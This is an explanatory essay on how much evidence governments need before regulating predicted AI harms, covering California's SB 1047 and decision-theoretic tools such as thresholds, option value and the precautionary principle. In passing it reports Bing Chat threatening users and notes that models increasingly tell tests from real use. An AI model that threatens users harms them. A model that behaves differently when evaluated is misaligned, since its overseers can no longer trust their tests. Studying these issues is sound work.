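# How Much Evidence to Require Before Acting on AI Harms That Have Not Yet Occurred

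## The dispute over acting before AI harms are seen

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to deal with both harms that have happened and harms that people expect. Victims and researchers have documented criminals using AI to run scams and to make sexual images of people without their consent. Nobody has yet seen an AI system give a novice the decisive help in building a biological weapon, or a wave of automated attacks shut down a national power grid. Harms like these, which people predict from theory, trends or tests but have not observed, are called speculative, though they may still be likely.

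Lawmakers, researchers and companies disagree about how much evidence to require before acting on a predicted AI harm. The evidence threshold for a measure is how probable the harm must be, or how well supported the prediction must be, before the measure makes sense. This threshold can differ between measures. Most people would ask for less evidence before requiring a company to file a report than before banning its product.

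### The quarrel over California's SB 1047

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, asked the California state senator Scott Wiener to put aside SB 1047, a bill Wiener was steering through the legislature. The bill would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps against any such ability they found. Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had led to mass casualties or weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren argued that the bill neglected "demonstrable" risks such as misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media in which people seem to say or do things they did not). Lofgren also objected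 that the bill tied developers' liability to tests and guidance that nobody had yet written.

Four days later, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their models. Wiener added that a legislature that insists on waiting for complete standards will never legislate. The two were partly arguing about different kinds of evidence, since Lofgren wanted evidence of harm and Wiener offered evidence of the models' growing ability and of expert concern.

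Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His reasoning only partly supports the common view of the veto as a victory for waiting. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". He objected that the bill's rules did not match the danger. SB 1047 selected models by their cost and the computing power used to make them, but smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules that drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI systems and their capabilities are heading.

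In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called any implication that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd". Newsom meanwhile convened a group of experts to produce the missing analysis. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), accepts modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence alongside observed harm. On that view, an unseen harm can justify a law, but how good the substitute evidence has to be remains open.

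### The case for waiting

A rule against a harm that nobody has seen can easily miss it, because the rule's writers have to guess how the harm will come about. For example, a US executive order and the European Union's AI Act both set thresholds based on the computing power used in training. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that no solid evidence supported these thresholds. Technical change has since strengthened this criticism. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers now also improve their models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, so a threshold based on training alone may fail to catch a capable system.

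Bad rules also tend to stay in place. Companies build procedures around them, agencies hire staff to enforce them, and firms that have learned to comply may come to like the barrier against newcomers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats early choices as hard to reverse for a related reason, citing the early internet, but concludes that risk assessment should happen at the start, while a design can still change. An industry that grows up without rules also becomes hard to change.

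Developers pay for compliance immediately, while the benefit comes later and only if the danger was real. Lofgren expected SB 1047 to make companies stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, because the original developer could be liable for a stranger's misuse. Lofgren cited Meta as a precedent, since it had withheld its advanced multimodal models from Europe over the rules there. In *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), partner Martin Casado argues that uncertainty alone about future rules already discourages open releases and favours large firms over startups. Wiener answered that opponents had also predicted an exodus before California passed its data privacy law, and the industry stayed. Meta's decision better supports a narrower claim, that people in a strictly regulated market may get some products late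 or not at all.

Finally, society can repair many harms after the fact. A fraud victim can sue, a platform can take down a fake, and a legislature that has seen the first hundred cases will write a better law than one that has seen none. Critics who want the law to address conduct rely on this argument. NetChoice (2024), in a joint letter urging the veto of SB 1047, objected that the bill would regulate the development of models instead of their misuse. The argument is strong for harms that come in many small instances but much weaker for a harm whose first instance could kill a great many people. People usually invoke the precautionary principle for harms of the second kind. The principle is a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to delay protection against serious harm.

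Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, sets perhaps the highest bar for evidence of anyone in the debate. Casado would depart from existing law only once researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Casado cites two earlier fears that were not borne out. Many people called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models have since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. People also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado could not find "a single meaningful example" of this. Casado has a stake in the matter, and said at an event covered by Fortune (2024), "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias".

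The second example fits poorly with the veto that Casado welcomed. Less than three months earlier, Newsom had listed threats to the democratic process, misinformation and deepfakes among the "current" risks that deserved legislation, in contrast to the catastrophes in SB 1047. So two opponents of the same bill disagreed about whether election deepfakes were a real danger or an imagined one. They could not both be right about the size of the problem, and researchers can now check because the elections have taken place.

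Casado attributes the call for evidence on marginal risk to leading academics, meaning Bommasani and the sixteen other researchers who signed *A Path*. But *A Path* asks for less evidence than Casado does, because its high standard applies to "highly committal policy". In the meantime, it recommends more transparency from developers, suggests a registry of capable models, and calls for an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring after release. It also calls for experts to agree in advance on which response would suit which finding, so that people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. A legislature could pass a disclosure law under this approach, whereas Casado would first require it to show that existing law falls short.

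### The case against waiting

The best-known reply is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The three AI researchers call evidence indispensable, but they argue that the current evidence is a skewed sample of the dangers, so requiring strong evidence before acting will leave some risks unexamined.

The evidence on AI harms is skewed partly because developers hold much of the information. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind the behaviour, so outside researchers could see the failure but could not study its cause. The evidence is also skewed toward what is easy to measure. Developers can train a language model to stop insulting a demographic group and test whether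 they succeeded. The subtler associations the model still makes about that group are harder to find, so they get less attention.

A high bar for evidence also favours action on harms that have precedents. Casper and colleagues recall the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. By then its record of success had helped engineers to discount safety warnings. They had early indicators, measurable signs that one would expect before the harm itself, but gave them too little weight because the shuttle had not yet crashed. The example is a good reason to take such signs seriously, but it gives less support to a prediction that rests on theory alone.

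Commercial interests also bias the evidence. Technology companies fund or employ many of the people who study AI. *A Path* has seventeen authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. They compare this to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which for years called for more research to delay regulation. Undisclosed ties are a fair reason to read an argument more carefully, but they do not make it wrong. *A Path* also proposes transparency and monitoring, which are unlikely to suit a company that wants to hide something.

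The strongest objection to waiting concerns incentives. Waiting is sensible if time brings knowledge, but little evidence may accumulate, even over years, where no law requires companies to look for risks and record them. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, since an engineer's worried email can later lose them a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register a model or report an incident. They concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is the reason to adopt process regulation, and they list fifteen process measures.

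Critics might call such measures burdensome, or a first step towards heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work, and that if new information leads voters to want stricter laws, that is how evidence-based policy should work. Their distinction is hard to apply, however. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described SB 1047 as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it required no licences. Lofgren objected that the same bill imposed liability for other people's misuse and included a shutdown requirement that would scare away any business building on the models. Wiener replied that the requirement covered only models still in the developer's possession. Much of the apparent dispute about evidence was about how burdensome the bill was.

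The bias argument cannot show that a danger exists. If companies could be hiding one, a lack of public evidence is weak reassurance, but anyone who wants a costly restriction still has to give a reason to expect the particular harm.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early on thin evidence may entrench measures that are useless or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected against a serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, although its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had publicly supported SB 1047.

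Every new technology poses some version of this problem, but Bengio and colleagues think it is unusually acute for general-purpose AI because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major laws take years. Developers keep much of their information about training data and internal tests private. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real tasks. There is solid observational evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

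A legislature can act on a harm that would not have come (a false alarm) or fail to act on one that does (a missed warning). With evidence of a given quality, lowering the threshold for action reduces missed warnings but increases false alarms. Casado's examples are all false alarms, while Casper and colleagues recall warnings that people ignored. Neither set of examples shows how often each mistake occurs. The mistakes are also hard to identify afterwards, because when people heed a warning and the harm doesn't occur, the episode can look exactly like a false alarm. Only better evidence reduces both mistakes together, which is why Bommasani and Casper, despite their differences, both ask for more disclosure and monitoring.

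### Capability, use and harm

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating three separate claims as one: that an AI system can do something dangerous, that people use it for that purpose, and that their use leaves anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

For cyberattacks, the evidence of what AI can do is stronger than the evidence of how much harm it has caused. In one competition, according to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were also using AI in their operations. Yet at the end of 2025 researchers could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, partly because a rise in recorded attacks may only reflect better detection.

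The evidence on persuasion is also weaker for real-world effects than for laboratory ones. Bengio and colleagues find strong laboratory evidence that AI systems can change people's beliefs, documented but not widespread use of AI for manipulation, and little systematic evidence that such manipulation works better than manipulation by humans. Part of the explanation may be that someone still has to get a message in front of people, which was always harder than writing it, and those people may also be hearing from the other side.

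Some deepfakes cause harm more directly than others. When someone makes and circulates a sexual deepfake, the victim suffers even if every viewer knows that it is fake. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said that somebody had made intimate images of them without their consent. A deepfake meant to swing an election succeeds only if voters see it, enough of them believe it or are at least moved by it, and they vote differently or stay at home as a result. It may still hurt a candidate or deceive a voter if the result stands, so finding that no election result changed does not show that no harm was done. Harm can also occur without a deepfake. A person can benefit by dismissing a genuine recording as fake, and this benefit, called the liar's dividend, can grow simply because the public has heard that convincing fakes exist.

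A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond a baseline, so the estimate depends on the baseline chosen. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI models with older tools such as internet search engines. Bengio and colleagues include both existing models and other technologies in the baseline, and report that some companies describe the risk they will tolerate in terms of marginal risk. A new model may add a great deal of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with the previous model. Over many releases, these small increases could add up to a large rise in total risk, even if no single release seems to matter.

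Different kinds of evidence bear on different claims. Tests for dangerous abilities and experiments on persuasion show what AI can do under controlled conditions. Counts of election deepfakes measure actual use, though they miss the deepfakes nobody noticed. Studies of single elections come closest to measuring harm. For harms that have not occurred, the evidence consists of forecasts that can be scored against events, experts' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, and the record of other hazards and of laws that came early or late. How probable a harm must be before a measure is worth its drawbacks is a separate question for decision theory.

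## What decision theory says about how much evidence is enough

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. For a predicted harm, this shows how probable the harm must be before a measure against it is worth taking.

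### One threshold for each measure

Suppose a harm would cost society an amount *L* and will occur with probability *p*. A government can take a measure that costs *C* whether or not the harm is real, and that would remove a share *e* of the loss. The measure saves *eL* if the harm is real and nothing if it isn't, so on average it saves *peL*. It is worth taking when *peL* is greater than *C*, which means when

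*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

Each measure against AI risk has its own evidence threshold. In one invented case, a safety-testing rule costs $2 billion and would halve a loss of $1,000 billion, so it is worth adopting if the probability of the harm is above 2/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%. In another, a ban costs $10 billion and would reduce a loss of $200 billion by a tenth, so its threshold is 10/(0.1 × 200), or 50%. A government that gave each harm a 5% chance should adopt the testing rule and reject the ban. The ban's threshold is 125 times higher because the ban costs five times as much, addresses a loss a fifth of the size and is a fifth as effective.

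People who seem to disagree about probability may instead disagree about one of the other quantities. When Newsom objected that SB 1047 would overlook dangerous small models, he was disputing *e*. Lofgren's prediction that developers would stop releasing open models was about *C*. Someone could fully accept Wiener's view of the danger and still oppose the bill on either ground.

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but a decision-maker can work with averages. If a harm would probably cost 100 but has a one-in-ten chance of costing 9,100, its average cost is 1,000, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely bad case. A government that planned for the typical case would set its threshold for acting ten times too high. Environmental economists often face this problem. Pindyck (2006) points out in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that pollution may do barely noticeable damage at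 low levels and catastrophic damage past a tipping point that nobody can locate in advance.

The same goes for the probability. An official who finds 0.1% and 5% equally plausible should act as if the probability were their average, about 2.6%, which is high enough to justify the testing rule but far too low to justify the ban. Some philosophers object that the weights behind such averages are often invented, and that an average based on invented weights is no better than admitting ignorance. Several versions of the precautionary principle start from that objection.

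### Acting now or waiting for evidence

So far the government's only choices have been to act now or never. Usually it can also wait for more evidence, which avoids *C* if the harm turns out not to be real. But a real harm may occur before the evidence arrives. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and assume that the evidence, once it arrives, settles whether the harm is real.

A government that acts now pays *C* for certain and still suffers the part of the loss that the measure cannot remove, so its expected cost is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. A government that waits pays nothing if the harm is not real. If the harm is real, the government suffers the whole loss with probability *q*. Otherwise it learns in time, pays *C* then, and suffers only the remainder. Its expected cost is therefore *p*[*qL* + (1 − *q*)(*C* + (1 − *e*)*L*)]. Comparing the two, acting now is better when

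*pqeL* > *C*(1 − *p*(1 − *q*))

The left side is what the government expects to save by having the measure in place if a harm occurs early. The right side is the cost of the measure, minus a small amount for the chance that the government would eventually have paid it anyway.

If *p* is 2% for the testing rule, five times its simple threshold, the better choice depends on *q*. When *q* is 0.1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.96, so waiting is better. When *q* is 0.5, the left side is 5 and the right side is 1.98, so acting is better. The two options break even when *q* is about 0.2. The chance to wait raises the rule's threshold from 0.4% to about 3.9% if the evidence will very probably come in time (*q* = 0.1), but only to 0.8% if it has an even chance of doing so (*q* = 0.5).

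If the first evidence is the harm itself, *q* is 1 and the formula reduces to the simple threshold, since decision-makers would learn nothing by waiting in time to prevent the harm. People who agree about the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about whether to wait, because some expect smaller accidents to come first and others don't.

The formula makes waiting look better than it is in at least two ways. First, it assumes that the measure works equally well whenever the government adopts it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that this is often false for fast-spreading harms. They compare AI to a pandemic, where closing a border early can work even on poor information, but waiting for good information may make the closure ineffective. If the testing rule would remove half of the loss when adopted now but only a quarter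 after a delay, acting now is clearly better at *p* = 2%, even when *q* is only 0.1.

The formula also assumes that the evidence will arrive. Casper and colleagues doubted this, because companies with no duty to look for risks may not look for them. Where nobody is collecting evidence, waiting is the same as doing nothing, and the simple threshold applies.

Rules that only produce information therefore have a value of their own. With *p* at 2% and *q* at 0.5, the government's best choice is to adopt the testing rule at once, for an expected total cost of 12. If better monitoring lowered *q* to 0.1, the better choice would be to wait, and the expected cost would fall to about 11. It would be worth paying up to about 0.96 for that monitoring, nearly half the cost of the testing rule, even though monitoring by itself prevents no harm.

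### Option value

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, while studying whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the idea independently. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner cares only about the average result.

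An invented example shows why. Building a resort in a valley would bring in 1 this year. Over the following years it would bring in a further 10 with probability 60%, or lose 10 with probability 40% because the valley turns out to have been worth more untouched. Building is irreversible. The average gain from building now is 1 + 6 − 4, or 3. Building next year, knowing no more than today, would give an average of 2, so the planner builds now. But suppose that research will settle the question within the year. A planner who waits will then build only if the news is good, and gains 10 with probability 60%, an average of 6. Expecting the research raises the value of waiting from 2 to 6, which is more than the 3 from building now.

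That difference of 4 is the option value, which environmental economists often call quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as the tax that a planner who ignored future information would have to put on development to choose correctly. They also stress that option value does not always justify waiting. If building now brought in 5 this year instead of 1, the planner should build at once, even if the decision were irreversible. And if no new information were coming, keeping the option open would have no extra value.

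The risk of irreversible harm from AI is a reason to act early, but laws can be irreversible too, which is a reason to wait. Pindyck explains that environmental policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. If a pollutant stays in the air for centuries, regulators who wait may learn too late that it is worse than expected. If a rule makes companies buy equipment that lasts for decades, regulators who act early may learn too late that the pollutant was harmless.

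Pindyck's survey of climate models found no settled answer about which effect is larger. Waiting was the better policy in several models, including Pindyck's own, because warming builds up slowly enough for later governments to correct course by cutting emissions a little more. Models that allowed for catastrophe could support earlier and stricter action, but only if pollution strongly raised the chance of the catastrophe, because cutting emissions can't prevent a disaster that doesn't depend on them. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Sims adds political inflexibility to the sunk costs and reports that the economic effect is often larger.

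These results apply only partly to AI. Greenhouse gases accumulate over decades, whereas AI systems improve within months, so a legislature that waits has less time to catch up. But advocates of waiting often worry that bad rules tend to stay in place, and that is the kind of irreversibility that favours delay.

Legislators have some control over that second kind. A law that is easy to repeal needs less evidence behind it than the same law made permanent. In the testing rule example with *p* at 2% and *q* at 0.1, waiting was the better choice. If the legislature writes the rule so that it lapses when the danger proves unreal, and this saves half of the cost, the net cost of acting early falls from 1.96 to 0.98. That is just below the expected saving of 1, so acting now becomes the better choice.

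### When the only way to learn is to use the technology

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner only has to wait for information to arrive. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where people discover AI's harms only by using AI. In that case, a pause would delay the evidence as well as the harm.

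Gans imagines a planner who decides, in each of two periods, how widely to adopt AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. If AI is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so a planner who knew of the harm would not adopt. The planner initially believes AI is harmful with probability *μ*. If it is, the chance that the harm comes to light in the first period equals the rate of adoption. The planner therefore learns nothing without adopting AI and is certain to learn the truth by adopting it fully. If AI is adopted and no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that it is safe.

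Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4, and the planner counts a benefit in the second period at 0.9 of its value today. Without any prospect of learning, the planner should adopt only if *μ* is below 25%. Now let *μ* be 30%. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But it also reveals whether AI is harmful. With probability 70% it is not, and the planner goes on to gain 1 in the second period, which adds 0.63 to the total. If it is harmful, the planner withdraws it and loses nothing more. The balance is a gain of 0.43, so a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good in the short run should still adopt it in order to find out. Writing *δ* for the 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile whenever

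*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*)

which here is about 39%. (The conference draft of the paper prints a minus sign in the denominator where its own working gives a plus.)

The result changes if the planner cannot withdraw AI after adopting it. With the same figures and *μ* at 20%, a planner who could reverse course would adopt fully, while one who couldn't would adopt at about two thirds of the full rate. Some adoption is still worthwhile for what the planner can learn from it. With *μ* at 26%, just above the point where a planner who could not learn would refuse AI altogether, the planner who cannot reverse course should adopt at a little under half the full rate.

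Gans wrote partly in answer to Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They assume that knowledge of harms comes with time, however little people use the technology, and that some industries may be unable to give it up after a disaster. Under those assumptions society should adopt slowly at first and speed up as years pass without trouble. They also find that a faster-improving technology can deserve slower adoption, because they assume that the damage grows with its power. Gans calls their kind of learning "lab learning", and compares the effect of each kind on early adoption with a world where no learning is possible:

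| How people learn of harms | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory, or with time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt on present beliefs, and a pessimist someone who would not.

The case for speed depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false. One is that people can learn about a system's harms only by using it. Gans defends this assumption for harms that depend on how people respond, such as the effect of chatbots on students' motivation, which is very hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The assumption is less convincing for questions that testers can investigate before anyone else has access, such as whether a model can explain how to make a toxin.

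Another assumption is that learning is proportional to adoption, so that the planner learns half as much from half the use. Fisher and Hanemann had already raised this problem in the dispute about land. An oil company has to drill to find out what lies under the sea, but a few exploratory wells are enough. If a limited release reveals most of what a general release would, the argument supports a trial rather than a rapid general release.

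The last assumption is that the first period's damage is bearable. This is reasonable for the harms Gans is mainly concerned with, which have precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. If *d* were 1,000 instead of 4, the planner should adopt only if *μ* were below about 0.2%, and even then only if someone could still switch the technology off after the damage. Gans's argument is therefore strong for election deepfakes, where a society can watch what happens and respond before the next vote, but weak for a harm that arrives all at once.

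### The precautionary principle

This approach requires someone to put numbers on *p*, *L* and the other quantities. The precautionary principle appeals to people who think nobody can do that for new technologies. Its versions differ so much that supporting one does not imply supporting another.

The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It states that governments facing a threat of serious or permanent damage may not use remaining scientific doubt as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This rules out the bad argument that a government must do nothing until the science is certain, but it does not specify what the government should do. Deciding which measures are "cost-effective" still requires a full calculation of costs and benefits. Anyone who uses the threshold formula already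 accepts the weak version, since the formula never requires certainty.

The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They start from the premise that experts generally agree the risk is not zero. That may be enough to show that a state must do something, but it cannot show which measure it must take, because a risk of one in a billion and a risk of one in ten are both above zero and would justify very different laws.

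Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof by forbidding an activity that might cause serious harm until its promoters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and later work. He argued that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each might cause serious harm. A ban on genetically modified crops might cost lives by keeping food scarce, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks, such as those of a new machine, but not others, such as those of going without it.

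A column in Daily Maverick (2019), a South African newspaper, also objects that a promoter could never meet a strict burden of proof, because no number of safe years can show that a danger does not exist, though a critic needs only one example to show that it does. In practice, regulators avoid this problem by specifying in advance which tests will be enough. Drug agencies do this, and they license medicines with known and sometimes fatal side effects. But a regulator that accepts some remaining risk is again balancing costs and benefits, with the promoter paying for the evidence.

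Several philosophers and lawyers have looked for a version of the precautionary principle that is neither trivial nor impossible to follow. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is absurd, since it would forbid people from ever flying. Gardiner restricts it to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing any other option. He also requires the threats to be realistic, but leaves open how to judge whether they are.

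AI fits these conditions badly in one respect, because many people care a great deal about what they might gain from it, including cures for diseases that are killing them now. Someone who thinks those gains are large cannot use Gardiner's rule to justify giving them up, though the rule could perhaps justify giving up a few months of faster progress.

Sunstein criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle but proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for worst cases to which nobody can assign a probability. Even then, Sunstein would have regulators consider what they would lose by eliminating the worst case and prefer the cheapest effective means. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) extends precaution to lesser harms and requires that a measure be proportionate to the threat. Steel answers Sunstein's objection with a consistency test. A regulator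 may not adopt a precaution if the same standard of evidence and harm would also rule out that precaution. If a vague possibility of disaster is enough to ban a technology, a vague possibility that the ban will cause disaster is enough to reject the ban. The regulator then has to raise the standard until it rules out only the technology or only the ban.

### The argument from ruin

The most uncompromising recent defence of a strong version is *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014). They accept that a government should weigh costs and benefits for most risks, but they make an exception for ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, when it would spread through a whole system.

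Their first argument is that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. A gambler who takes one bet with a one in 10,000 chance of losing everything will probably be fine. After 1,000 such bets the chance of ruin is about 10%, after 10,000 it is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%, even though each bet looked as reasonable as the one before. Similarly, a society that accepts every small risk of destroying itself because the risk is small will eventually destroy itself.

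Their second argument is that extinction is permanent, so the loss should be treated as infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis should not be used for such risks and that anyone who proposes a potentially ruinous activity must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

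Taleb and colleagues hold that a clean record is little proof of safety, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next round safe. They also argue that doubt about scientific models is a reason for more caution, although it is commonly used as an argument for waiting. If the models may be wrong, the true range of outcomes is wider than they suggest, and a wider range includes a greater chance of ruin.

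The paper applies its rule sparingly, exempting vaccines and small-scale nuclear power, where an accident would be terrible but local. It does apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and which by 2014 made up roughly nine tenths of the corn and soybeans in the United States. Most criticism has been about that choice. The Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, objects that the paper uses formulas of little relevance to biology and ignores the biological limits on how far an altered gene could spread. The risk consultant David Ropeik, in Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, finds the logic of accumulating risk persuasive but sees no evidence that modified crops could cause anything like extinction. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was generally sympathetic to Taleb's outlook.

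Taleb and colleagues reply that one does not ask the carpenter who built a roulette wheel about the odds. This reply is incomplete, because probability theory can only show what follows if each use of a technology carries some fixed chance of ruin. Whether it carries such a chance is a question about plants, or about software, and the people who study them have the relevant evidence.

Ruin becomes certain only if people keep taking the risk indefinitely and it does not shrink fast enough. If the first exposure carries a risk of one in ten thousand and each later exposure carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below two in ten thousand, however long the series. The risk from a technology may shrink in this way as engineers learn to make it safer, but it may grow if each version is more powerful than the last.

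Treating a loss as infinite causes a worse problem. Suppose a ban on some technology also carries a tiny chance of ruin, perhaps because the technology would have helped to stop a pandemic. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so the government cannot choose between them by comparing expected losses. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating nature's own risks as practically zero, arguing that life has survived them for billions of years. But this assumes that some probabilities are too small to matter, which the infinite loss was supposed to rule out. Treating the loss as enormous but finite solves the problem. Probabilities then affect the comparison again, and the threshold formula applies with a very large *L*.

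A substantial part of the ruin argument still holds. Governments should add up risks over all the occasions on which people will take them, and should not treat a short run of good luck as proof of safety. They should also ask early whether a failure would stay local. Researchers may be able to answer that question by studying how systems connect, long before anyone can estimate *p*.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

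A finite but enormous *L* raises a different problem, because the threshold *C*/(*eL*) falls as *L* rises. Someone could therefore seem to justify any measure, however small the probability of harm, by imagining a large enough loss. For example, if a measure costs 2 units and would halve a loss of a trillion units, the threshold is a probability of four in a trillion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known form in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with an enormous number of happy days of life. The man is almost certain this is a lie. But however small a probability he gives the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

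One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, which the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested setting at one in ten thousand. The gambler's figures above show the problem with this, since a company could release thousands of systems that each carry a risk just under the cut-off but together make disaster likely. Whether the risk counted as negligible would depend on whether the systems were assessed separately or together.

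No one has found a neat theoretical solution either. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), imagine someone who is certain to get a very good prize and receives a series of offers. Each offer slightly lowers the chance of winning and vastly increases the prize. Accepting any one of them looks sensible, yet someone who accepts them all ends up with almost no chance of winning an unimaginably large prize. There are three ways to respond, all unattractive. One can accept that result, refuse a vastly better prize at some point to avoid a tiny drop in probability, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

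The worry is less serious for policy than it looks, because the formula contains *e* as well as *L*. Justifying a measure requires showing that it would reduce the loss, and for a far-fetched danger there is usually no reason to think it would. If nobody knows how a catastrophe would come about, nobody can say whether a given law would make it more or less likely, and the best estimate of *e* may be close to zero. Similarly, the mugger's victim has no better reason to think that handing over the wallet will bring the reward than to think that refusing will. Evidence about how a harm would occur therefore supports both the claim that the harm is possible and the claim that a particular measure would help.

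Measures also compete for money. A government cannot pay to prevent every catastrophe it can imagine, so it should start where each dollar reduces expected loss the most. A danger with some evidence behind it will normally come before one with none, unless the second would do enough additional harm to outweigh its lower probability.

Most importantly, Pascal's mugging concerns probabilities far smaller than the ones people usually argue about. The testing rule's threshold was 0.4%, or one in 250. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year, and this isn't considered fanatical. Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but their estimates are mostly well above the range where Pascal's mugging arises. Critics can fairly say that those estimates are poorly founded, but that objection concerns the evidence for *p* and would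 apply equally if the loss were small.

### How much proof to ask for

How much evidence a legislature should require depends on the law's probability threshold and on how probable the harm seemed beforehand. Suppose that before seeing any tests, a reasonable person would give a harm a probability of 0.1%. To reach the testing rule's threshold of 0.4%, that person needs evidence about four times as likely to appear if the harm is real as if it isn't, which a suggestive laboratory result might provide. To reach the ban's threshold of 50%, the person needs evidence about a thousand times as likely to appear if the harm is real, which few single studies could provide.

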